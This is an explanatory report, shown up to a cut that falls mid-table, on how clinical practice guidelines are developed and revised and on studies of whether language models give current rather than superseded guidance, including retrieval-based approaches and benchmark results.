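# Clinical AI and medical guidelines: can language models keep up with changing standards of care?

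## What medical guidelines are and what it takes for a model to follow them

A clinical practice guideline is a document in which a professional society or public body recommends how to care for patients with a given condition, based on a review of the evidence. Each recommendation sets out what to do, for whom and under what conditions. In cardiology alone, Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, counted nearly 11,000 recommendations in 76 guidelines that the main European and American heart societies published between 2013 and 2024. Health services expect doctors to know the current guidelines in their field, apply them to each patient, and depart from them when there is good reason.

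Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text, now do some of the same work. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospitals and software makers use them to summarise records, write notes, converse with patients and support early clinical decisions. A model used for this work has to meet the same standards of care as a doctor, and those standards keep changing.

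### From evidence to recommendation

Guidelines come from public bodies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and from specialist societies. The issuing body convenes a panel. A methodologist, a health economist, a secretariat and a team that reviews the published studies support the panel, and patients and other interested groups also contribute. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes this arrangement and GRADE itself (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method for rating evidence and grading recommendations that an international working group has developed since 2000. By 2016 more than 90 organisations used it, including WHO and NICE, according to *The GRADE evidence-to-decision framework*.

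A GRADE panel starts by framing a question that specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and a set of outcomes. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) describes this structure in detail. The panel rates each outcome as critical or as important but not critical. The review team then searches for every relevant study and estimates the treatment's effect on each outcome.

Next the panel judges the certainty of evidence, meaning how confident it is that the studies show the true effect. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, start at high certainty, and other studies of treatments start at low (Guyatt 2025, the fourth article in the same series). Five problems can lower the rating: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, conflicting results, patients or treatments that differ from the ones in question, too little data to estimate the effect precisely, and signs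 that some results went unpublished. Three things can raise it: a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and known distortions that would have hidden the effect rather than produced it. The panel then grades the certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. High means the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and very low means the true effect is "likely to be substantially different" (*Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*).

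To turn this into advice, the panel weighs benefits against harms and burdens and judges what patients value, including the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important. The strength of a recommendation is how firmly the panel advises the action. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a recommendation should be strong when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and conditional (or "weak") when the balance is less clear. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary, and matter most when the panel takes the perspective of a whole population.

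Panel members negotiate a guideline's final wording. For *European Guideline on Pre‐Operative Prevention of Surgical Site Infections Following Digestive Surgery*, panel members discussed the evidence in an online Delphi process (structured rounds of comment), a steering committee drafted the recommendations, and the panel then proposed changes and agreed on the text.

Schünemann and colleagues call the separation of a recommendation's strength from the certainty of its evidence the defining feature of GRADE. The two are easily confused because strong recommendations generally rest on high or moderate certainty, but high certainty does not always lead to a strong recommendation. For example, several randomised trials provide high-certainty evidence that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy lengthens life by a few months on average in patients with locally advanced lung cancer that surgeons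 cannot remove. Chemotherapy also brings considerable harm and burden, and patients differ in whether they would accept that for a few more months of life. A panel may therefore reasonably make only a weak recommendation for it.

A strong recommendation can also rest on low-certainty evidence. The Endocrine Society, an American association of hormone specialists, has strongly recommended against testosterone supplements for men with prostate cancer. The population is men whose bodies make too little testosterone, the condition that triggers the advice is prostate cancer, and the action is to withhold the supplement. The certainty is low because testosterone probably improves quality of life in men who lack it, while only weak evidence suggests that it makes prostate cancer spread. The panel still made the recommendation strong because the possible harm is so grave. *When to make strong recommendations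 based upon low or very low confidence*, from the guideline-publishing platform MAGICapp, lists five situations that can justify this and describes them as cases where a panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

How a clinician should use a recommendation depends on whether it is labeled strong or weak. A strong recommendation should apply to all or almost all patients, without a careful review of the evidence each time, according to *A guide for health professionals to interpret and use recommendations in guidelines*. A weak one usually requires looking at the underlying evidence and deciding together with the patient. So a model that presents a weak recommendation as an instruction misstates it, even though it names the right action.

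### How guidelines change

Developers traditionally revise a guideline by publishing a new edition. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* reports that 14 of 35 handbooks on guideline methods advise a review within two to three years of publication, though guideline developers admit they find such deadlines hard to meet. Between editions, a society may issue a focused update on part of the topic. One body may also revise another's guideline. For example, the European guideline on surgical infections updates an earlier one from WHO.

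Developers of a "living" guideline monitor the evidence continuously and revise single recommendations without waiting to redo the whole document. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) describes how NICE ran 26 of these guidelines during the pandemic. Staff searched for new studies every week and checked ongoing trials every month. A relevant study could trigger an update, and so could a change in law or policy, the withdrawal of a drug, a safety warning, or data showing that the disease had changed. On average, 29 days passed between the decision to update and publication. Living guidelines are awkward for people and machines to track because one line can change while the title and the surrounding text stay the same.

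NICE's ordinary guidelines had a median life of 60 months, according to an earlier analysis cited by McFarlane and colleagues. Some individual recommendations go out of date sooner. Research reviewed in *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* found that about 20% did so within three years. Recommendations in the living COVID-19 guidelines changed much faster, with a median survival of 739 days across all 1,182 recommendations and 335 days for those about drugs. However, a pandemic is an extreme case, and more than half of the 1,182 recommendations were about running services rather than treatment.

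Cardiology guidelines provide a more stable comparison. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) and the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) use their own labels in place of GRADE's. Class I means that doctors should do what is recommended, classes IIa and IIb indicate progressively weaker support, and class III means that the treatment does not help and may harm. Level of evidence A stands for several randomised trials or one large one, B for a single trial or observational studies, and C for expert opinion. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) took 619 class I recommendations from 11 ACC/AHA guidelines and looked for each one in the next edition. The societies had kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2%, and dropped 10.8%. The share kept varied widely, from 15.4% in one guideline to 94.1% in another.

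Recommendations with better evidence were more likely to survive. Those backed by multiple randomised studies stayed in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.7% for those based on opinion. The COVID-19 guidelines showed the opposite pattern. Treatment recommendations backed by quantitative evidence lasted a median of 205 days, compared with 354 for those based on the committee's consensus. The two findings are probably compatible, because several completed trials tend to settle a question, whereas in 2020 and 2021 a treatment with any trial data was likely to get more within months. If so, a model's developers need to know both the evidence grade and whether researchers are still running trials to judge how long a recommendation will last.

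Most cardiology recommendations are not backed by level A evidence. Gomes and colleagues found that 48.9% of the recommendations in their 76 guidelines were class I, while 14.1% had level A evidence and 46.0% rested on expert opinion, and these proportions barely changed over the twelve years. Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019) had earlier found, in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, that level A evidence supported 8.5% of ACC/AHA recommendations and 14.2% of ESC ones, with no improvement on the previous editions. Even among class I recommendations, the share was only 14.2% in the American guidelines and 21.5% in the European. Level A evidence is scarcer still in some areas, such as heart disease in pregnancy, where the ESC's 2025 guideline has one level A recommendation out of 208, according to *Assessing the efficacy of the ESC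 2025 guidelines*. Expert opinion is often right, and some questions are hard to test in a randomised trial. Still, on Neuman and colleagues' figures, recommendations based on expert opinion are the least likely to last into the next edition.

Sometimes a randomised trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser one, which is called a medical reversal. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) covered ten years of one leading journal and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40.2%) reversed the practice and 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) later found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%. Many of those trials tested new treatments, however, and the reversals make up about 24% of the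 1,644 trials that tested something already in use. These proportions don't apply to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to run a trial on a practice that somebody already doubts.

Guidelines had endorsed some of the reversed practices. National stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs after a stroke. A 2009 trial of about 2,500 patients found clots in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, and the stockings caused more adverse events (5% against 1%). American and British obstetric colleges supported immediate delivery when a woman's waters broke between 34 weeks and term. A 2016 trial found that waiting did not significantly increase infections among the newborns, and that the babies delivered at once had more trouble breathing. Writing from before 2009 that favours the stockings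 is still in libraries and on the internet, where language models get their text.

### Where a language model's medical knowledge sits

A language model can draw on medical knowledge from two places. The first is its parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Developers set these in pretraining, which adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next word across vast amounts of text. The advice in a guideline, the textbook chapters that repeat it and the older advice it replaced all affect the same numbers, so the model contains no separate list of guidelines that someone could correct.

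Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. A recommendation that appeared after the cutoff cannot be in the model's parameters. If it appeared only weeks before, the model may have learned it weakly, because articles, lecture notes and patient leaflets had been repeating the previous version for years.

Developers can change the parameters afterwards, and Ren and colleagues describe several ways to do so. Continued pretraining gives the model more text from one field, such as medical literature or hospital records. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to a score for each answer it produces. All of these methods require data and computing power, and the updated model is again fixed, so it starts to go out of date immediately.

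The other place a model can get a guideline is the text supplied with the question. A user can paste the guideline in, or software can add it through retrieval, which means finding documents when someone asks a question and giving them to the model before it answers. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so the maintainers can replace a document the day a revision comes out. The model then has to use the supplied text even where its parameters would lead it to give an older recommendation.

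Checking the answers is also difficult, because a test may involve tens of thousands of free-text replies, more than doctors could read. Researchers therefore often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, used one to score eight models on 32,155 recommendations, and asked 56 clinicians to check the process. Agreement between the judge and the clinicians ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to compare models, though at the lower end doctors would dispute a fair number of individual verdicts.

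### The abilities that following a guideline requires

It is tempting to treat "following guidelines" as one skill, and to assume that a model which does well on medical examinations has it. The work involves at least six abilities:

1. knowing the current recommendation, in the modest sense of stating it reliably when asked;
2. knowing that it is current;
3. carrying a change in the guidance into the advice;
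4. applying the recommendation to a particular patient;
5. choosing between sources;
6. seeing when to depart from the recommendation.

A model can know what a guideline recommends without knowing whether the recommendation is current. If it correctly answers that stroke patients should not routinely wear compression stockings, its answer matches the newer guidance, but this doesn't show that it can tell superseded advice from current advice on other questions. Models also often fail to name the guideline a recommendation comes from, which probably makes it hard for them to say which edition is in force. Tan and colleagues built a conversation around each recommendation and asked eight models to identify the recommendation and name its guideline. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, identified 79.5% of the recommendations and named the right guideline for 29.7%. The other seven models,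 released between April 2024 and August 2025, named the right guideline for between 3.6% and 13.2%.

An answer can reflect a change in a guideline and still give incorrect advice. For example, a revision might lower the dose of a drug, narrow the group who should take it and add a blood test after a month. An answer that mentions the new guidance and gives the new dose shows recognition of the revision, meaning it reflects that something changed. If the answer omits the blood test, or still recommends the drug for people who should no longer take it, it falls short of full incorporation, which requires every clinically relevant part of the change and nothing that was superseded. A patient who follows this partly updated advice could be worse off than under either version of the guideline, since no panel reviewed that combination.

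The clearest evidence that recognizing a recommendation and applying it to a patient are separate abilities comes from Tan and colleagues. They also measured adherence, the agreement between a model's advice and what the relevant guideline recommends for that patient, by having each model continue a conversation in which the recommendation applied. Meta's small Llama 3 8B model, from April 2024, had identified 79.4% of recommendations and GPT-5 had identified 79.5%, but Llama's adherence was 21.8% and GPT-5's was 63.2%. Both models' scores should drop somewhat, because producing a recommendation unprompted is harder than spotting it in a finished conversation, but that doesn't explain why GPT-5's adherence was about three times as high. Both models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the percentages are dated. Ren and colleagues also found a pronounced gap between models'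 examination scores and their accuracy on decisions drawn from real hospital data.

Guidelines are hard to apply partly because the relevant facts about a patient are not always obvious. The Endocrine Society's advice on testosterone is a single sentence that any model could learn. To apply it, a model has to notice that a man asking about tiredness and a low testosterone reading had prostate cancer four years ago, even if he mentions the cancer only in passing or it appears in another part of his record.

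The last two abilities require judgement about the guideline itself. Issuing bodies sometimes disagree, and a model can follow one body's recommendation exactly when the patient's doctors work under another's. A recommendation written for typical patients will also sometimes be wrong for an unusual one, for instance if a second illness makes the standard treatment dangerous. A high adherence score is no evidence that a model would identify such cases. If its developers trained it mainly by rewarding agreement with guidelines, it may have had very little practice at judging whether a guideline applies.

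## What models remember of past and current guidelines

Pretraining doesn't require a language model to record when a text was written or whether a later document withdrew it. Dates appear in the training data only as words like any others, and most medical advice in a textbook chapter, patient leaflet or forum post has no date beside it. A model can therefore learn a recommendation very well but almost nothing about when it was in force.

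Older advice also tends to appear more often in training data. Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the studies on one medical question. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched for the titles of thousands of these reviews in the training data of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish that data. The earliest reviews appeared most often, and the typical count fell almost steadily with the year of publication, since older work has had longer to spread across the web. The same should hold for guidelines. If a society recommended one drug in 2010 and replaced it with another in 2022, the training data of a model with a 2023 cutoff covers twelve years of text repeating the first recommendation and about one year repeating the second.

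A model trained on a recent copy of the web can still reflect older information, because most of the pages are old. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which version each model predicted best. RedPajama, an open model, predicted the 2019 versions best, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The researchers attributed this to old pages in new web crawls and software that fails to remove near-duplicates.

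A model also has no single consistent internal date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gives the example of OLMo2-7B, whose training data run to December 2023. Its present is September 2018 when measured by the text it predicts best, but 2024 when measured by the year at which it switches from past to future tense. Models may also contain some recent knowledge that they don't use by default. In *Set the Clock* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 to answer as of 2021 or 2022, which improved its answers to questions about those years even though the prompt mentioned no date.

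### A test built from real revisions

The most direct test of how this affects guidelines is TempoMed-Bench, which Guan, Jin and colleagues published in May 2026 in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They began with about 23,000 articles labelled as guidelines in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. A language model checked whether each was a guideline from a professional society and looked for earlier guidelines from the same society on the same topic. This produced 3,411 guideline histories, many with only one earlier version. Some of the guidelines in these histories are only loosely linked. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) rechecked the histories for their own benchmark, in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, and were confident that 1,266 links were direct revisions.

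The questions come from a smaller set of guidelines, those with the full text of both versions available. One model extracted pairs of older and newer recommendations that differed, and a second model rejected any pair whose recommendations concerned different patients, disease stages or decisions. The remaining 721 pairs each became a multiple-choice question about an invented patient, with five options: the newer guideline's recommendation, the older one's, two plausible but wrong alternatives (distractors), and "I don't know".

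One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. Under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline, she is not obese because the threshold is 25. Under the 2024 guideline, doctors confirm excess fat with another measure, such as waist size, and then look for illness resulting from it, so she has clinical obesity. The question names the society and the year, so a model that picks the 2022 answer to the 2024 question does so despite being told which edition to use.

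Guan and colleagues gave each model three versions of every question, varying the order or labels of the options. These are some of the results:

| Model | Current answer | Outdated answer | Distractor | "I don't know" | Invalid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
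| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong treatment or test, it chose the outdated one 84% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. This may be partly because the outdated option comes from a real guideline, while a language model made up the other two, which are probably easier to reject. Still, the result is consistent with GPT-5's mistakes coming mostly from outdated knowledge rather than from a lack of knowledge.

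The accuracy column also depends on how often a model answers. GPT-4o scored low largely because it chose "I don't know" for more than a third of the questions, but it gave outdated advice half as often as GPT-5, which may serve a doctor better. The percentages describe systems from 2024 and 2025, all well behind the strongest models of December 2026.

### Why there is no cliff at the cutoff

If models' knowledge ended sharply at the training cutoff, accuracy would stay level for guidelines published before it and collapse for those published after. Models' knowledge of news roughly follows this pattern. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1,713 questions about events nobody could have predicted, and looked for sudden drops in the scores. xAI's Grok-4 averaged 1.67 points out of 2 on events up to November 2024, after which its score fell within weeks.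 The score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, possibly because its developer trained it in stages. A stated cutoff can also be misleading. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its score dropped in September 2023.

Guan and colleagues found no such drop for guidelines. When they grouped the questions by the year of the newer guideline, accuracy declined gradually and roughly in a straight line, with no obvious break at any model's cutoff.

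The lack of a collapse after the cutoff is easier to explain, because a guideline published in 2025 mostly rests on trials, earlier editions and expert papers that were already in circulation. That makes its content easier to predict than events such as deaths, and explains how GPT-4o could give advice that matched guidelines newer than the model, as Tan and colleagues found. Multiple-choice questions can also contain hints. In one published TempoMed-Bench item about safety checklists in radiotherapy, the current answer is the longest option, and the case description mentions staff who want automation and are tired of static lists. A model could pick the right answer without having seen the guideline.

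The decline before the cutoff is more worrying because the model could have seen those guidelines. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training data. *Facts Fade Fast*, by Vladika and colleagues, offers some support. They turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews into questions about whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. The average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before 2016. The paper puts the models' cutoffs in 2023, so a cutoff can't explain a decline that started six years earlier.

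Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, looked at citations, a more direct measure of how much people write about a piece of evidence. They tested models on questions from 8,533 Cochrane reviews published since 2010. GPT-5 answered 59.1% correctly for the least-cited reviews and 79.1% for the most-cited. They summarize the effect as roughly 30% higher odds of a correct answer for each doubling of citations. But their detailed result is an odds ratio of 1.34 per unit of the logarithm of citations, which is about 22% per doubling if they used natural logarithms.

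Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so Wang and Chen also checked accuracy by year of publication. Accuracy stayed between 55% and 65% for reviews from 2010 to 2015 and did not rise steadily with age, so they concluded that prominence matters rather than age. That is plausible, but well-cited reviews may also have clearer conclusions. GPT-5 was much better at questions whose answer was "yes" than at those whose answer was that no good evidence exists. If well-cited reviews more often end in a "yes", some of the citation effect is unrelated to memory.

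This leaning towards "yes" is a separate problem when guidance changes. Wang and Chen also tested the smaller GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, on questions from the running text of guidelines, and it got only 31.6% right when the answer was "no". In one case, the source stated that a needling treatment for neck pain gave no added benefit, but the model answered that it did. A medical reversal is usually a similar finding that a treatment doesn't help, often published in a less famous paper than the one it overturns.

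### Verdicts that changed

*Facts Fade Fast* includes 1,535 Cochrane questions that reviewers had examined more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to judge whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. By 2019 the evidence supported a benefit, though possibly a small one. Vladika and colleagues checked all 512 verdicts by hand and put the questions to eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025. The models gave the outdated verdict 32.0% (OLMo 2) to 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time.

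A model guessing at random among the three possible verdicts would give the outdated one about a third of the time, so these figures are close to chance. The models' scores against the latest verdicts were also close to chance. Six of the eight models matched the outdated verdicts better than the latest ones, but by less than five points. The experiment mainly shows that these models knew little about questions where the evidence had changed. It is weaker evidence that they had firmly stored the old answers. TempoMed-Bench is better evidence of that, because GPT-5 easily beat chance on it and still leaned towards superseded advice when it erred.

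### Asking about the past

Guan and colleagues also tested models on superseded guidelines. They kept each patient case the same and changed only the guideline year in the question, so that the older recommendation became the right answer. Each model's accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its score on current guidance. GPT-5 dropped from 79.7% to 37.7%, and GPT-4.1 from 78.1% to 27.4%.

They suggest that training may make models forget historical knowledge. Models may instead retain the old recommendation but fail to recall it because the year in the question is too weak a cue. The study design may also exaggerate the drop, because the case descriptions were originally written to test the newer guideline and may steer a reader towards it.

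These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Models do worse on topics whose guidelines changed recently, and within a topic they do worse on superseded guidelines than on current ones, because in both cases they tend to give whichever version they learned most strongly. A guideline last revised in 2012 has had years to fill the training data, so a model usually gives its recommendations rather than those of the 2005 edition. A guideline revised in 2024 has had less time, so the model still tends to give the previous version's recommendations. The year in the question changes the answer less than it should.

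A third experiment checked whether models know when guidance changed. The researchers took histories with exactly two versions and turned the old and the new recommendation into statements. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether the most recent guideline at that date agreed with each statement. Here is how it would look for an imaginary guideline from 2010 that the society revised in 2018:

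| Statement | 2012 | 2016 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old advice, correct replies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New advice, correct replies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Old advice, model that knows only the latest version | No | No | No | No |
| New advice, model that knows only the latest version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

GPT-5 switched its answers at the right year in 3.6% of cases, almost certainly two out of 55. Guan and colleagues don't state how many histories they used, but every percentage they report for this test is a multiple of 1/55. GPT-5 switched at the wrong year in three cases, got only the latest version right in seven, and gave replies that fit no pattern in the other 43. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 12%, which is low across the whole range. GPT-4.1 got one case right, and a difference of one case is too small to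 show that GPT-5 is better.

The scoring also penalizes some correct answers. Guan and colleagues expect a model to agree with the old advice for every year before the revision. In the imaginary case above, that includes 2003, seven years before the society issued any guideline, so a model that correctly answered "no" for that year would count as inconsistent. A consistent model is also not necessarily accurate. Google's MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from 2025, had the lowest share of inconsistent cases because it answered "yes" to every question in 29 of the 55.

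### What search tools added

A model with a search engine might avoid these problems by looking up the edition in question. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two systems that let a model search the medical literature, ToolUniverse and Biomni, and repeated the multiple-choice questions.

| Model and tool | Current guidance | Historical guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
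| with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The changes range from a loss of 3.15 points to a gain of 14.14, with the largest gain on historical guidance. Even then, GPT-5 got only about half of the historical questions right.

GPT-5 scores 79.7% without tools here but 70.7% in the main results, and Guan and colleagues do not explain the difference. Excluding invalid replies and "I don't know" answers raises GPT-5's main score from 70.7% to 79.8% and GPT-4.1's from 71.1% to 78.1%, which probably accounts for the higher baselines. If the researchers did not exclude the same kinds of replies when they scored the search tools, the comparison understates how much the tools helped.

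Guan and colleagues attribute the small gains to conflicts between the documents the tools retrieved. In their example, the model was asked what follow-up a 2022 Spanish guideline recommends after treatment for a rare stomach and bowel tumour. The tools found the right guideline but also retrieved other web pages, including references to older editions, and the model answered incorrectly. The model may also have lacked the passage it needed, because the published search log shows only an abstract and some short excerpts from the guideline, without the complete follow-up schedule.

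Other results also suggest that the right text matters a great deal. Wang and Chen gave GPT-5 the abstract of the review behind each of 500 questions it had answered incorrectly, and it then got 79% of them right. When they instead gave it three related abstracts from a literature search that excluded the original review, it got 23% right. Vladika and colleagues added the first search result to each of their 512 questions, and the scores of five models rose by 3 to 16 points on a 100-point scale.

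### When superseded guidance is worth knowing

A model that retained only the latest version of every guideline would be close to ideal for a patient asking what to do today, and safer than one that also retained old advice. But other medical work depends on knowing what the advice used to be.

Models most often need past guidelines when they read medical records. Suppose a doctor saw the Korean woman from the obesity question in 2023 and wrote that she was not obese, which was correct under the guideline at the time. A model that applied only the 2024 definition to her record would report a missed diagnosis, and might do the same for thousands of other patients if a hospital used it to audit past care. The error is more serious when a complaint or lawsuit depends on whether a doctor met the standard of the time. Researchers also need past guidelines when they read an old trial, because the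 comparison group received whatever treatment was standard that year.

Advice about current care sometimes requires knowledge of old guidelines. A patient may still be taking a drug that a guideline recommended ten years ago, or may bring in a leaflet printed before a revision. To explain why the new advice differs, a model has to identify the old advice as formerly correct. Judging by the yes/no test, GPT-5 could rarely do this.

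One approach is to build dates into the model. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained separate small models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question concerns a given date, the system switches off every model whose training text ends later and combines the predictions of the rest. This cut errors caused by using later knowledge by up to 15%. Faro and colleagues tested the system on general language tasks rather than medical ones, and excluding later text is not enough to determine which of two earlier guidelines was in force.

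## Giving the model the current guideline when it answers

Wang and Chen found that GPT-5 could correct most of its errors when given the right abstract, but the search tools that Guan and colleagues attached to it helped much less. Retrieval probably accounts for much of the difference. Software has to find the current guideline, pick out the part that applies and pass it on intact, and guidelines make all three steps difficult.

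### From guideline to answer

Most retrieval systems split each guideline in advance into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because a whole library of guidelines is too long for a model to read with every question. Splitting can separate a recommendation from its conditions. One example is WHO's 2024 hepatitis B guideline, which Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025) used to test OpenAI's GPT-4 in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*. The guideline recommends treating patients aged 12 or over who have more than 2,000 international units of viral DNA per millilitre and a level of ALT, a liver enzyme, above the upper limit of normal. It sets that limit at 30 units per litre for men and boys and 19 for women and girls. If the limit is in a different passage from the recommendation, the model will probably use a more familiar limit, and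 could tell a woman with an ALT of 25 that she does not qualify.

Tables and flowcharts cause a related problem. When software converts a PDF to plain text, a dosing table can turn into a string of numbers without column headings. A flowchart may disappear, or keep the words in its boxes but lose the arrows between them. Those arrows often show the decision pathway, the ordered series of conditions that a clinician should check.

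The system then builds an index. Typically, a small model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. Embeddings are poorly suited to telling editions apart, because two passages on the same subject may differ by a single zero. WHO's hepatitis B guideline, for example, set the viral DNA threshold at 20,000 units in 2015 and 2,000 in 2024. The index therefore needs to record the edition separately from the text. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each medical claim to a record of the issuing organisation, year, version, region, target population, threshold, exact source text, and laboratory method and units. It also stores the strength of a recommendation and the certainty of its evidence as separate fields.

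The software searches the index for the passages closest to the question. This works best when the question names the disease, but a description of a patient's symptoms often doesn't. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) let Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five reference documents by title from a list of 354. Its choices included the right document in 97.3% of cases about treatment, but in only 56.1% of cases where the diagnosis was still open.

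A ranking step then determines which results to keep. An old edition can easily rank first, because it may match the question as well as the new one does, and because more pages on the open web repeat it. Keeping more results increases the chance of including the right document, but also adds others that the model may use instead. When Bergamaschi's team raised Gemini's limit from one document to nine, the right document's average share of the selection fell from 58.3% to 19.2%, and the quality of the advice hardly improved beyond a limit of three.

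Finally, the software places the chosen text in the prompt, and the model answers and cites its sources. If the prompt mixes American and British passages, the model can combine one country's threshold with the other's drug, producing advice that appears in neither country's guideline. A genuine citation can also mislead, for example if the recommendation covers a different group of patients.

### Five hepatitis B cases

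WHO published its new hepatitis B guideline on 29 March 2024. Within a week, before GPT-4 could have learned it, Siepmann and colleagues tested the model on five vignettes (short written patient cases), each designed so that the 2015 and 2024 guidelines gave different answers. One patient was a 36-year-old man with a raised ALT and 3,000 units of viral DNA, who qualified for treatment only under the new threshold. Another was a pregnant woman in an area without the usual laboratory tests. The 2015 guideline had no treatment recommendation for her, while the 2024 guideline allowed preventive treatment to protect the baby.

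GPT-4 answered each question twice, first unaided and then with the complete 2024 guideline attached. Seven physicians judged whether the answers for the five cases agreed with the new guideline. Agreement rose from 51% (18 of 35 verdicts) to 91% (32 of 35). Clarity also rose, from 1.86 to 2.86 on a three-point scale.

This is an early, small study of an old model. The physicians agreed only moderately about which answers matched the guideline (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also always asked first without the guideline, then with it in the same chat, so the second answer could have benefited from the first. An improvement this large is still hard to explain without the guideline, and the researchers report that GPT-4 mostly followed the 2015 version when it had no document. They attached the correct file themselves, so the study didn't test whether a search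 would have found it.

### A larger test, with and without the right document

The evaluation that Bergamaschi and colleagues published in November 2026 is much broader. Google built it with the publisher BMJ from BMJ Best Practice, an online reference work that summarises guidelines and other evidence for each condition, so it measures agreement with those summaries rather than with any one society's guideline.

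Gemini 3 Flash extracted the possible diagnoses, tests, complications and treatment pathways from each document, then wrote vignettes to fit them. Automated checks compared the extracts and the vignettes with the original text. The main test has 3,200 vignettes from the American edition, split evenly between diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications. Seven Gemini models each wrote five plans for every patient. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the plans on a four-level scale, and adherence is the share of plans rated at the top level.

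These are the results for the weakest and strongest of the seven models:

| What the model had | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| Web search | 71.9% | 83.4% |
| Up to five full documents it chose | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| Excerpts it chose from up to five documents | 78.5% | 91.3% |
| The correct full document | 77.5% | 92.4% |
| The relevant excerpt from the correct document | 86.1% | 96.2% |

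Web search barely helped either model, perhaps because both had already learned most of the American guidance. Giving Gemini 3.8 Flash the correct document cut its failures from 16.9% to 7.6%, and giving it the excerpt halved that rate. The smaller model did slightly better with excerpts it had selected itself than with the whole correct document, so a shorter text may help a weak model more than a search that always finds the correct document.

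Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute the excerpt's advantage over the full document to distraction. A full document covers many types of patient, levels of severity and lines of treatment, so the model can follow advice meant for a different situation. That is plausible, but the design also favours the excerpts, because Gemini wrote the vignettes from these same structured extracts. They therefore contain the material behind each expected answer, with much of the rest removed. An excerpt that a hospital's software took from a guideline would rarely fit the patient so closely.

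The remaining errors fall into four groups:

| Type of error in Gemini 3.8 Flash's plans | Full document | Excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted a first-line treatment or main test | 1.49% | 1.01% |
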